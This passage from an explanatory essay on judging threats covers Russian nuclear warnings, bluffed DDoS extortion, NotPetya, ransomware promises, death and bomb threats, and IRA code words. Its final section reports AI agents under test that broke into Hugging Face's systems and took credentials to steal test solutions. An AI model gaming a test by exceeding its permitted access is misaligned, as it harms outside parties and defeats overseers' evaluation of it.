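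The American alarm of 2022 fits Press's theory better. Woodward reports that the estimated chance of a nuclear strike rose tenfold, although Russia had made several nuclear threats without acting on them. Russia had more to lose by then because its army was in danger of a major defeat. But US intelligence had also learned that Russian commanders were discussing how they might use a nuclear weapon, and that information would raise the estimate under either theory. Press's history describes how leaders judge threats, but it does not prove that they are right to ignore a country's past behavior.

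To judge the next Russian warning, someone who follows Sartori would start by counting the earlier warnings that Russia clearly failed to carry out. Someone who follows Press would ask how close Russia is to losing something it could not bear to lose. In Press's view, the fallen bridge matters mostly because it makes Crimea harder to supply and defend, and the CIA reportedly thought that if there were an attempt to retake Crimea, a nuclear strike might be as likely as not.

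## Two online extortion campaigns, 2016 and 2017

In spring 2016, more than 100 businesses received a threat with a clear price and deadline, and nearly all of them refused to pay. By contrast, people still argue about whether anyone has met the conditions of Russia's threats.

The senders called themselves the Armada Collective. They demanded between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, and threatened anyone who didn't pay with a *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many computers. In *Empty DDoS Threats*, Prince (2016) reported that neither Cloudflare, the internet security company he runs, nor its competitors could find any attack on anyone who had received the emails since March.

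### A shared payment address

The senders told several businesses to pay the same amount into the same Bitcoin address at the same time. They claimed they would know who had paid, but a Bitcoin payment doesn't include the payer's name, and they told recipients not to reply. They therefore had no way to tell which companies had paid.

The senders threatened to attack companies that refused to pay and promised to spare those that paid. The shared address showed that the promise was empty, but the threat could still have been real, because the senders could have attacked every company on their list.

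Let *u* be the chance of an attack if a company refuses, *v* the chance if it pays, *D* the damage an attack would do and *C* the price. If the company considers only its own losses from this threat, paying makes sense when

(*u* − *v*)*D* > *C*

With a shared address, *u* and *v* are equal, so the left side is zero and paying wastes money however likely an attack is. A company that knew the address was shared could decide not to pay without working out whether the senders were bluffing. It would still need to estimate *u* to decide how much to spend on protection.

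A company that didn't know might reasonably have paid. If it expected an attack to cost $200,000, paying $4,600 was worthwhile as long as doing so lowered the chance of an attack by more than 2.3 percentage points. Each recipient saw only one email, and the pattern became clear when security companies compared many of these emails.

The better evidence of a bluff was that the deadlines passed without an attack. By the formula used for Russia's threats, 100 refusals with no attack give an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of an attack after the next refusal. But the 100 cases were not independent, since a single decision by the senders to attack nobody would explain them all. The figure also doesn't cover other people who used the name. Softpedia's *Armada Collective Copycats Made $100,000 Only from Empty DDoS Threats* reports that two VPN services, BlackVPN and Cloak, received similar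 threats and were attacked, and suggests that more than one copycat group was active.

Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks, which would normally give it a reason to exaggerate the danger, but Prince told potential customers that this threat was empty. However, the company also had an interest in discrediting the senders, who had boasted that they could get past its defences. Its sample probably doesn't leave out many attacks, because a business under attack has more reason to call a security company than one that has only received an email.

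### Borrowing a reputation

The senders invited recipients to search for "Armada Collective" on Google. The results described an earlier group that had carried out its threats in 2015, although its attacks were much smaller than it claimed. It was probably the same gang as DD4BC, which launched 141 attacks in a year, according to SecurityWeek's *Empty DDoS Threats*. Softpedia's *Armada Collective DDoS-for-Bitcoin Group Now Threatens Ransomware Infections* (2016) reports that the encrypted email service ProtonMail paid the Armada Collective $6,000 to stop an attack. The group went quiet in November 2015, and police arrested alleged members of DD4BC in January 2016.

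The copycats benefited from the reputation the earlier group had built by attacking people, without having to earn it themselves. But they did not copy the group's habit of launching a small attack before sending a demand. Such an attack is a costly signal of the kind discussed in "China's warning over Korea, 1950", because a bluffer would have to obtain the means to carry it out. Since no attack came before the demands in 2016, recipients had reason to doubt the threat as soon as they read the email.

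Once Prince's article appeared near the top of the search results, the name stopped being useful. Within days, someone sent at least 500 emails in the name of another known group, Lizard Squad. Paine pointed out in *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* that these emails also shared one Bitcoin address, whereas a genuine group would give each target its own. His test was useful at the time, but new Bitcoin addresses are free, so any bluffer who read about the test could pass it by giving each target a different address.

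A recipient who remembered the Armada Collective's threats as bluffs would also have been misled later. Cloudflare's *Using DDoS threats to extort organizations* says that attackers using the name in 2020 carried out their threats. Cloudflare could not tell whether any of the same people were involved.

Published estimates of what the 2016 group earned differ. Chainalysis, a company that traces Bitcoin payments, found that victims had sent more than $100,000 to the group's addresses, or about 22 payments at the lowest ransom. Prince also wrote that the group had collected "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Both could be true, since the Chainalysis figure is a minimum, but only the Chainalysis figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated.

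### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, computers in Ukraine and then around the world stopped working and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. The program responsible, which became known as NotPetya, resembled Petya, a piece of *ransomware* from 2016. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money for the key needed to read them. NotPetya spread partly through updates to MEDoc, Ukrainian tax accounting software, according to Virus Bulletin's *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain* (2017).

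Victims were supposed to pay and then email the attackers an identification code shown on the screen. In earlier versions of Petya, this code contained information the attackers needed to recover the key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reported that the new code was random, so the attackers could not get the key from it. *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017) found that the old program could reverse its changes to a disk, while the new one overwrote part of the disk without saving the original data. The email provider had also closed the attackers' address. Analysts at IBM noted that criminals rarely rely on one address, because a provider can easily shut it down.

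Kaspersky and Suiche concluded that NotPetya was a *wiper* (a program meant to destroy data) disguised as ransomware. They reasoned that anyone who wanted ransoms would have made recovery possible, so the attackers must have wanted something else. Suiche thought the attackers used the disguise to make the press look for criminals instead of a government.

This argument depends on the attackers having been competent. Readers who commented on Kaspersky's post asked whether NotPetya might just be badly written ransomware, or whether the attackers might have kept a list matching each random code to its key. A list would have worked only if the program sent the attackers the keys, and Kaspersky did not say in the post whether it did. Suiche himself called the overwriting "sloppy", acknowledged that on most computers it mainly affected unused space, and described a bug in the encryption. WannaCry,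 which had spread a month earlier, directed most victims to the same three Bitcoin addresses, apparently because of a programming error.

But even an accidental flaw is evidence of motive. Attackers who want ransoms have a strong reason to test whether victims can recover their files, because other victims will hear about it if they can't, while attackers who want to destroy data have no such reason. Suppose 5% of attackers who want money would release a program that leaves victims no way to recover their files, compared with 80% of those who want destruction and are pretending to want money. The likelihood ratio would be 16, which would raise the probability of a destructive aim from 10% to 64%. The use of Ukrainian tax software would raise it further for anyone who knew of Russia's earlier cyberattacks on Ukraine.

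In February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over it and other attacks. Russia denied responsibility. If the governments are right, the attackers almost certainly meant to do damage, but they may have either disabled recovery deliberately or never checked that it worked.

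A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The prosecutors said that a hospital group, a drug company and a FedEx subsidiary had together lost nearly $1 billion.

Paying achieved nothing in either the 2016 or the 2017 campaign. The Armada Collective copycats had not set up a way to track payments and apparently did not attack, since both would have taken work that their bluff did not require. NotPetya's victims saw the demand only after the program had damaged their computers, so *u* and *v* were both 1. A payment system that cannot work is a good reason not to pay, but it does not show whether the threat is a bluff or the harm has already happened.

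### Criminals who need to be believed

Most extortionists want to collect ransoms from many victims, so they need a reputation for keeping promises as well as for carrying out threats. A victim has no reason to pay if he thinks they will publish his data anyway. A bargaining model in *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) has separate variables for how far the victim trusts the attacker and how credible the threat is.

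The need for a reputation makes a criminal keep only those promises that other people can check. Let *F* be the future income he would lose if people found out that he had broken a promise, *r* the chance that they would find out, and *g* what he gains by breaking it. He does better to keep it when

*rF* > *g*

A victim who buys a key learns within hours whether it works, so *r* is high. If he pays the criminal to delete stolen data, he can't check whether another copy exists, so *r* is close to zero. If *F* is $10 million and a copy of the data is worth $20,000, the criminal gains by keeping the copy whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.2%.

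LockBit, a ransomware group, rented its software and websites to other criminals, whom it called affiliates. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many lawyers and security advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because they assumed it had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. They were applying to a promise the same reasoning from motive that people use to judge whether a threat is a bluff.

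Police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the group had not routinely deleted stolen data after victims paid. Until then, a victim whose data stayed unpublished could not tell whether LockBit had deleted it or kept it.

After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologized, gave the hospital a free key that it could check, and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. Nobody outside the group could check the expulsion. The agency also found that LockBit had lied about it, and the affiliate went on to build 127 more attacks.

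LockBit did not always keep promises that victims could check, either. The agency found many cases in which LockBit's decryption keys failed and nobody helped the victims who had bought them. Such failures may be due to incompetence or bad luck. In January 2020, Coveware was negotiating with a gang that vanished for weeks and then said a virus had made its whole team ill. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic began and it recalled evidence that the gang was Chinese.

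Exposure seems to have hurt LockBit. Max Smeets, a researcher with access to the seized data, told Computer Weekly (*Streisand effect*) that 80 affiliates had received ransoms under the old version of LockBit. A relaunched version collected only eight payments in its first few months. The first figure counts affiliates and the second counts payments, and they cover different periods. LockBit had also lost its servers and many of its affiliates, and sanctions on its leader made paying the group legally risky. The figures therefore can't show how much of the decline was due to its damaged reputation.

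### False claims of stolen data

Many gangs now copy a victim's data before encrypting it, so they can also demand money not to publish it. Some only pretend to have copied it. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (2023), Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or an incident response company. In about half of the cases, they could not tell whether data had been stolen, even in hindsight.

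Evidence of theft can help the victim as well as the criminal. In one case, the criminals sent a list of stolen files, and the victim paid to keep its customers' data private. In another, the victim decided from the list that the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the criminals published them.

Meurs and colleagues model these claims as a signalling game. Let *V* be the victim's extra recovery cost without a key, *T* the harm if the criminals publish stolen data, *L* the legal and other costs of paying, and α the chance that they have stolen anything. If only criminals who have the data claim to have it, a victim will pay up to *V* + *T* − *L* after a claim and *V* − *L* without one. If all criminals make the claim, the victim cannot tell who is lying and will pay up to

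*V* + α*T* − *L*

With values chosen to resemble real attacks (*V* = 20, *T* = 10, *L* = 10 and α = 0.6), a victim facing honest criminals pays at most 20 if data was stolen and 10 if it wasn't. If every criminal claims to have stolen data, the victim pays at most 16. The average ransom is 16 in both cases. Lying moves money from criminals who have stolen data to criminals who haven't, because victims allow for the lies.

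The model has five equilibria. Meurs and colleagues think the most realistic is the one in which criminals claim to have stolen data whether or not they have. It occurs when faking the evidence costs less than the extra ransom it brings, which is 6 with these values.

Making it more expensive to fake evidence can help criminals. In another example, raising the cost from 2.5 to 7.5 increases their average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. Criminals without data stop faking evidence and save the expense, while those with data become more believable and can charge more.

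The model assumes that victims know how often criminals steal data, which would be hard to learn about a new group. In January 2026 a group called 0APT appeared and listed more than 200 supposed victims in about a week. Its downloads contained random data or nothing, according to the security company Halcyon (2026). Some of the organisations it named were real, and Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026) says a few reportedly began emergency investigations.

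Researchers quoted by Computer Weekly said that established gangs usually space out their announcements and offer proof. GuidePoint Security's *0APT and the Victims Who Weren't* (2026) advised listed organisations that a claim was almost certainly invented if they had found no ransom note or encrypted files and nobody had contacted them. ThaiCERT's *Infighting in the Ransomware Scene* (2026) reports that a rival gang later broke into 0APT's site and exposed its list as fake.

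The companies on the list may not have been the main targets of the deception. CybersecAsia reports that 0APT asked criminals for a deposit of one bitcoin to become affiliates. The operators of an earlier fake gang, Mogilevich, admitted to cheating other criminals out of about $85,000. If 0APT was doing the same, a listed company that assumed it was the main target would have misjudged the group's motive. Halcyon warns that groups that make false claims can still be dangerous.

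### Whether paying works

Meurs and colleagues also assume that paying reduces how much data the criminals publish. If paying prevents only a quarter of the harm, *T* is effectively 2.5 instead of 10, and the most a victim should pay when everyone claims theft falls from 16 to 11.5. If the criminals have encrypted nothing, *V* is zero and paying is not worthwhile with these values.

Recent evidence suggests that the benefit of paying is often small. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) says that criminals often keep, resell or reuse stolen data after payment. Coveware's estimates come from its own cases, and its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software, which is an alternative to paying ransoms. Nobody has measured how often criminals break promises to delete data, and a criminal who quietly keeps a copy would not appear in the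 figures.

Even a criminal who keeps a promise to delete stolen data cannot stop others who have it from using it. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a separate group had samples of the data and the names of the affected companies. In August, ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026) described a group called Ransom Busters, which offers to break into extortionists' servers and delete stolen data for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers suspect that the original criminals, or people connected to them, run the service.

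Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* says that 69% of organisations that paid a ransom reported more than one attack. Without a figure for organisations that refused, this doesn't show that paying caused the later attacks. Organisations with poor security may be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again. Similarly, Smeets found that companies that paid LockBit got more press coverage than companies that refused, but this doesn't show that paying caused the coverage, because serious attacks are more likely to lead to both payment and news stories. "Deciding when a mistake would be catastrophic" also discusses whether concessions invite more threats.

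Victims have become less willing to pay for silence. Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in a 2021 campaign of mass data theft by the gang Cl0p, and about 2.5% in a larger campaign in 2023. It recorded no payments in another campaign in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, a record low of 15% of victims paid across all the cases Coveware handled in which criminals stole data without encrypting anything.

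Yet the average ransom in Coveware's cases, including those with encryption, rose to nearly $1.9 million that quarter, while the median fell to $150,000. Coveware attributes much of the rise to a gang that stole confidential records from law firms. A firm that expected to lose $100 million if its clients' secrets became public could reasonably pay $2 million to reduce that risk by more than two percentage points, even if it thought the gang would probably keep a copy.

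## Threats to kill and bomb threats

Ransomware gangs threaten so many victims that a company like Coveware can track what happens afterwards. Threats to kill are also common enough for researchers to measure how often they are carried out. The rate they find depends heavily on what they count as carrying out the threat.

### People convicted of threatening to kill

Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007), in *Threats to kill*, started with all 668 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria of making threats to kill in 1993 and 1994. About ten years later, they searched police records and traced 613 of them.

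| What the threatener did within ten years | Share of the 613 |
|---|---|
| Killed the person they had threatened | 0.8% (5 people) |
| Killed or tried to kill that person | 1.3% (8) |
| Killed anyone | 3.1% (19) |
| Offended against the same person in any way, including further threats | 13.9% (85) |
| Received a conviction for any violent offence | 44% |

Someone who has received a death threat mostly wants to know the first two figures. The last figure is more relevant to a psychiatrist deciding whether a patient is dangerous, and by that measure the threats were a serious warning.

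These rates could be too low for threats in general because convictions miss a lot of violence. The courts had also dealt with everyone in the sample and sent some to prison, so nobody knows how many would have killed if the police had done nothing. But the rates could also be too high, because the sample probably contains worse threats than average. A threat was a crime in Victoria only if it frightened the victim, and surveys in several countries suggest that only about 30% of people who receive frightening threats report them.

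The sample also includes few threats to strangers. Where the relationship was known, about 38% of the threats were to partners or relatives and 36% to acquaintances or co-workers. Warren and colleagues did not separate threats that came with a demand from those that did not, so their figures can't show how often a threatener acts after a demand is refused.

They calculate that the homicide rate was over 100 times the rate expected by chance. But 60% of the sample were in court mainly for something more serious than the threat, and violent criminals kill more often than other people whether or not they threaten anyone first. The study did not compare the sample with similar offenders who had made no threats, so it can't show how much the threat itself adds to the risk. Among people who stayed out of prison, however, those whose main or only offence was the threat later killed at about the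 same rate as those with more serious charges (2.4% against 2.7%), so the people with more serious charges did not account for all the killings.

People with no earlier convictions were more likely to become violent than people with a record. Criminologists usually find the opposite, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, a clean record is a poor reason to dismiss a threat.

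Sixteen of the threateners killed themselves, more than three times the number who killed the person they had threatened. An observer who argues that a man won't kill because he would spend his life in prison assumes that the man expects to survive.

### Making a threat and posing one

The US Secret Service studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent American, or come close to it, between 1949 and 1996, as Fein and Vossekuil (1998) describe in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*. Fewer than a tenth of them had made a direct threat against the target, either to the target or to the police, according to Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*. In a later study of another 58 attackers, only 5% had directly threatened the target, according to one of its two researchers in Ontic's *Public Figure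 Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*.

Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. People make a threat by communicating it, and pose one if their behaviour suggests that they are considering an attack, planning it or acquiring the means. According to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs, many people who make threats don't pose one, and some who pose a threat never make one.

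The share of threateners who attack is easy to confuse with the share of attackers who threatened. The table gives invented counts for two groups of people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened and attacked | 8 | 6 |
| Threatened but did not attack | 992 | 4 |
| Attacked without threatening | 2 | 54 |
| Share of threateners who attacked | 0.8% | 60% |
| Share of attackers who had threatened | 80% | 10% |

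Group A might be angry former partners, who threaten often and seldom attack. Almost every attack in that group follows a threat, yet a person who is threatened will probably not be harmed. In Group B most attackers make no threat beforehand, but anyone who does receive one has good reason to be very worried.

Vossekuil and colleagues call it a myth that people who make explicit threats are the most likely to attack. The finding that under a tenth of attackers threatened first does not refute that belief, because it leaves out everyone who did not attack. Suppose 8% of future attackers threaten a public figure first, compared with 0.1% of other adults. A threat would then be 80 times as common among future attackers, which makes it strong evidence of danger, even though waiting for threats would miss 92% of attackers.

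Vossekuil and colleagues tell investigators not to ignore any threat. They also point out that a prompt response may have stopped some people who made threats from attacking, in which case they would not be among the 83.

What a threat means may also depend on why someone makes it. *Grievance-fueled violence*, a journal editorial, summarizes *Threats to public figures and association with approach*, in which James and colleagues examined 126 cases of worrying messages and visits to public figures. Among people with a grievance, those who made more threats were more likely to turn up in person. The association disappeared when the researchers analysed everyone together, regardless of motive. An assessor who ignored motive would therefore have concluded that the threats were uninformative, although turning up is only a proxy for violence.

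### What assessors look for

Few of the 83 attackers had warned their targets, but two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack. They told relatives, friends or colleagues, or kept a diary. Threat assessors call this *leakage*. It can be better evidence than a threat because the speaker usually isn't trying to get anything from the listener. A man who writes to his former employer that he will release chlorine may only want to frighten the employer, but he has less reason to bluff when he tells his brother to stay out of town on Friday.

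Assessors also look for *fixation*, a preoccupation with a person or cause that increasingly takes over someone's life. They ask whether the person making the threat has prepared, for example by getting a weapon, watching the target's movements or testing the security, and whether he can get near the target. The U.S. Department of Justice's *School Threats Prevention Resource Guide* includes access to weapons and the capacity to carry out an attack among its themes for investigators, along with protective factors, which make violence less likely.

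Vossekuil and colleagues add questions about recent losses, desperation, and whether what the person says matches what he does. Investigators check the answers with people who know him. They start even when concern is low so they can intervene early, for instance by getting him treatment or settling a dispute about his pension.

Profiles of assassins can mislead. In 1975, the accepted profile was a slightly built, unemployed man between 20 and 40, born abroad, with delusions. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was a stocky American accountant in her mid-40s with no history of delusions.

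Hostility was also a poor guide to whom the 83 would target, because they chose people who suited their motives, and those motives often had little to do with dislike. Many considered more than one target, and some chose whoever was easiest to reach. One would-be attacker said he would have voted for his target if he hadn't been in jail charged with trying to kill him. An investigator who cleared him because he didn't dislike the politician would have been looking for the wrong motive, since someone who wants to be famous, or to die, doesn't need to dislike his victim.

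Experts disagree about the role of mental illness in these attacks. Vossekuil and colleagues say that it rarely played a major part and that most of the attackers were not mentally ill. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a British unit of police and mental health staff, cites Dietz and Martell's (2010) claim that every adequately documented attack on an American public figure was carried out by a mentally disordered person. Some of the disagreement must be about definitions, because Vossekuil and colleagues accept that almost all the attackers had some psychological or emotional problem. Both sides agree that behaviour before an attack can give warning. Vossekuil and colleagues add that even the mentally ill attackers could usually plan, so mental illness is no reason to assume that someone is incapable of an attack.

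Behaviour that looks alarming after an attack may be common among people who never attack anyone. The National Press Foundation's *Three-Quarters Of Attackers Raised Concerns Before Strikes* (2023) reports that, in a Secret Service study of 173 incidents of mass violence, at least three-quarters of the attackers had worried people around them beforehand. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an assessor would also need to know how many harmless people worry their families and colleagues, and that number is presumably large.

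### How well structured assessment predicts violence

In *structured professional judgment*, an assessor works through a list of factors that research has linked to violence and then decides how much weight to give each one in the case. Actuarial tools instead calculate a score with a fixed formula.

Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined results for tools of both kinds from 73 samples with 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those rated as low risk. The usual measure of accuracy, the *area under the curve*, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who becomes violent has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The median for the violence tools was about 0.72.

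That is useful where violence is common but much less useful where it is rare. The violence tools picked out 92% of the people who later became violent but also 64% of those who did not. Suppose a tool did equally well at predicting which threateners would kill the person they had threatened. Among 1,000 people like those in Victoria, about 8 would kill. The tool would flag 7 of them along with about 635 others, so only about 1% of the people flagged would kill, compared with 0.8% of the whole group. Its low-risk rating would be more helpful, since only about one in 350 of the people it cleared would kill.

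Warren and colleagues built their own statistical model to predict later violence from mental disorder, substance abuse, age at first conviction and the absence of a record. Its area under the curve was 0.76, which they warn may be too optimistic because they tested the model on the same people they used to build it.

Neither result shows how well threat assessors judge someone who has just made a threat. That is hard to measure because a good assessor acts on what he finds. If an assessor rates a man as dangerous, has the man's guns removed and no attack follows, the assessor may have prevented a murder or misjudged a harmless man.

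### Bluffers in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding in advance who is bluffing. In experiments by Renate Geurts, Pär Anders Granhag, Karl Ask and Aldert Vrij, participants read about an invented dispute, then played the threatening side in an interview with the other party. Geurts's thesis, *Interviewing to assess and manage threats of violence*, describes the first experiment, in which 157 people had a low, medium or high likelihood of carrying out their threat. Those most likely to act gave the least detail about how they would do it. Geurts had expected them to give the most, since they would have thought it through.

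A second experiment, with 179 people, produced the same difference. *Eliciting information from people who pose a threat* (2016) reports that bluffers also added more than the others when the interviewer asked follow-up questions. Suspicious questioning did not widen the gap. In a third experiment, with 120 people, a friendly interviewer learned no more than a direct one. The participants often said they had tried to prove that they could carry out the threat and to conceal other information.

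The results make sense if a bluffer mainly needs to be believed, while someone who means to act has a plan to protect. China also had a plan to protect when it hid its army in 1950. For the plant manager, a long and precise letter about valves and wind direction would be evidence that the engineer knows the plant, but not that he intends to use that knowledge.

Treating detail as a sign of bluffing would be risky. Nobody in the experiments had a real grievance or could have hurt anyone, and the differences were between averages. A bluffer who has read the research can also give less detail.

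In their fourth study, *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues gave three fictitious cases to 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 other people. The cases involved a violent partner, a man angry with a government minister and an employee in trouble at work. Participants estimated the risk of violence from 0 to 100% and rated how much each of 57 details raised or lowered it.

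The three groups rated the details similarly, and all of them gave the highest risk ratings to threats the person had communicated. Their overall estimates differed in only one case, the violent partner, where the professionals saw less danger. The professionals agreed with each other more, splitting over whether a detail raised or lowered the risk in 3 of 51 instances, compared with 14 among the other adults. They also asked for more of the information that research suggests is relevant.

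The study has no accuracy score for either group, because invented cases have no true outcome. Agreement within a group doesn't show that its judgments are accurate, since the senior Israeli officers who read Hamas's plan in 2022 mostly agreed with each other too. The closest available figure comes from research on ordinary lies. Schenk, in a student thesis, cites a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that put people's average accuracy at 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants recognized 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. But a threat is partly a statement about what the speaker will choose to do, and he may not know himself whether he will carry it out.

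A threat's wording may also give clues to whether the threatener intends violence. Hurt (2020), in *Pledging to Harm*, notes that legal systems assume it does, but that researchers have rarely tested the assumption.

### Bomb threats

People who make bomb threats are usually anonymous, so an assessor can't ask their relatives what they have been doing. *Assessment procedures in anonymously written threats of harm* describes anonymous threats as increasingly common and notes that little is known about how experts handle them.

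There seems to be no reliable national figure for the share of bomb threats that involve a device. Recent waves of threats suggest the share is very low. In December 2018 someone emailed organisations across the United States and several other countries, saying a bomb would go off unless they paid $20,000 in bitcoin, and police found no bombs. Police also found none after threats to dozens of historically Black colleges and universities in early 2022. India's government counted nearly 1,000 hoax threats to airlines and airports between January and mid-November 2024.

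One person can produce a large part of such a count. In 2018 an Israeli court convicted a young man over about 2,000 hoax threats to airlines, schools and Jewish community centres. Suppose a country has had 1,000 bomb threats, 10 of them with a device, and then one hoaxer makes 2,000 calls. The share of threats involving a device falls from 1% to 0.3%, although everyone else's threats are as dangerous as before.

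Bombers in American schools seldom give a warning, though the figures are old. Graeme Newman's police guide *Bomb Threats in Schools* (2005) cites federal records of 1,055 incidents between 1990 and early 2002 in which someone placed a bomb on school premises. Only 14 came with a warning, so evacuating only after threats would have missed nearly all of those bombs.

### The IRA's code words

The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, often did give warnings, because it wanted to cause damage and disruption but lost support when it killed civilians. Hoaxers also telephoned the police and newspapers, so IRA callers gave a code word that police and some newsrooms recognised. The code word worked because hoaxers did not know it. Unlike the costly signals in the Korean case, it required no sacrifice from the sender.

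Suppose the police receive 1,000 calls. Ten are IRA warnings about real bombs, ten are IRA warnings about bombs that don't exist, and 980 are from hoaxers who don't know the IRA's code word. The chance that any given call is about a real bomb is 1%. It rises to 50% if the caller gives the code word and falls to almost zero if they don't. The code word can't raise the chance above 50%, because it only identifies the caller as the IRA, which gives it in both kinds of call.

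On 15 June 1996 a caller with a recognised code word warned of a bomb in the centre of Manchester. Police moved about 75,000 people away before it exploded more than an hour later, injuring over 200 people but killing nobody. The following April, coded warnings led police to clear about 60,000 people from Aintree racecourse and postpone the Grand National. They found no bomb. The IRA could cause the second evacuation with warnings alone because earlier warnings, like the one in Manchester, had been true.

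An authentic warning could also be too late or too vague to help. In Birmingham on 21 November 1974, a caller used a code word and named two buildings, but not the pubs where the bombs were. The first bomb exploded about six minutes after the call, and the bombings killed 21 people. On 21 July 1972 the IRA set off about 20 bombs in Belfast in just over an hour. It had telephoned warnings, but there were too many bombs and false alarms for the police and army to clear every place in time, and nine people died.

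The Real IRA, which had split from the Provisional IRA, bombed Omagh in August 1998. Its callers gave a recognised code word but described the location badly, as near the courthouse. Police correctly believed that there was a bomb, but they led people away from the courthouse and towards the car that contained it. The explosion killed 29 people.

### When the threatener has unusual means

Few alarming threats are carried out, partly because most people who make them are unable to. Suppose 1,000 people threaten to release a dangerous chemical, but only 20 have access to it. If four of those 20 release it when the target refuses their demands, the rate is 0.4% for everyone who made the threat and 20% for those with access. Once the plant manager knows that the engineer's password works, the 0.4% rate no longer applies to the engineer.

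The 20% is invented, though, and the real figure could be much lower. People with access to dangerous systems have usually passed background checks and have careers to lose, so they may be less likely than the average threatener to carry out a threat, even though they are more able to. Past cases can't settle this, because very few people with working access to a chlorine tank have ever threatened to open it. If nothing happened in those few cases, that would be as inconclusive as Russia's unexecuted threats. A larger reference class would have to include people like the man with 2,000 hoax calls, and the analyst's choice of class would determine the estimate, as with the hijackings before 2001.

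Vossekuil and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging a rare attacker by general risk factors. An assessor may rate someone with few of these factors as low risk despite clear evidence of planning. They recommend starting from the facts of the case. The engineer may be sober, middle-aged and free of convictions, but the manager should pay more attention to the plant's access log, which would show whether he has logged in since he was fired and which valves he looked at.

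## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, found an intruder in its systems and had little evidence except logs. The intruder demanded nothing, so there was no bluff to judge. Over the next six weeks, several groups tried to work out the intruder's motive, with better evidence each time.

### An unidentified intruder

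Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the break-in to an automated system built from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by itself. The intruder had got into some internal datasets and taken several credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to a service. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

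Almost any intruder takes credentials, whether they want to sell data, spy or do damage. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets, which was some evidence against sabotage, although a saboteur caught early might leave the same traces. The software also appeared to be built on a security research tool, but criminals can use those tools too.

Few analysts would have considered that the break-in might be the work of a program cheating in an exam. Like the police who listed only two destinations for the lorry thief, the rest could not have found that explanation by reading more log entries, because they had left it off their list.

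### OpenAI's admission

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's own network started an investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. OpenAI's technical report says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials when OpenAI staff passed them on. Simon Willison called this his favourite detail (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). An OpenAI address also appeared in Hugging Face's records. The match was strong evidence of who was responsible but gave little indication of the motive.

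On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work for the test. OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

Once people knew that the intruder had been taking a test, cheating became the obvious explanation. But OpenAI stood to benefit from that explanation, since cheating sounds less alarming than a program with aims of its own. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, linked to a commentary that raised the possibility, in its title, that it was all "a very bad marketing stunt". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the two companies described materially different routes into the system. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous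 Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the accounts as one intrusion seen from opposite ends. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI was involved, so it was probably not taking part in a stunt.

### What 17,600 actions showed

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on 27 July, according to HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). In the summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company said it had recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to "steal the test solutions".

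The best evidence of the intruder's motive was the customer content it left unopened. It had reached deep into the company's systems, yet it opened only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test. Suppose a thief looking for data to sell had a 2% chance of opening only such datasets, and a program interested in the test had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is 30, which would raise a 10% probability that the intruder was interested in the test to 77%. An analyst could make this estimate without knowing about OpenAI's admission.

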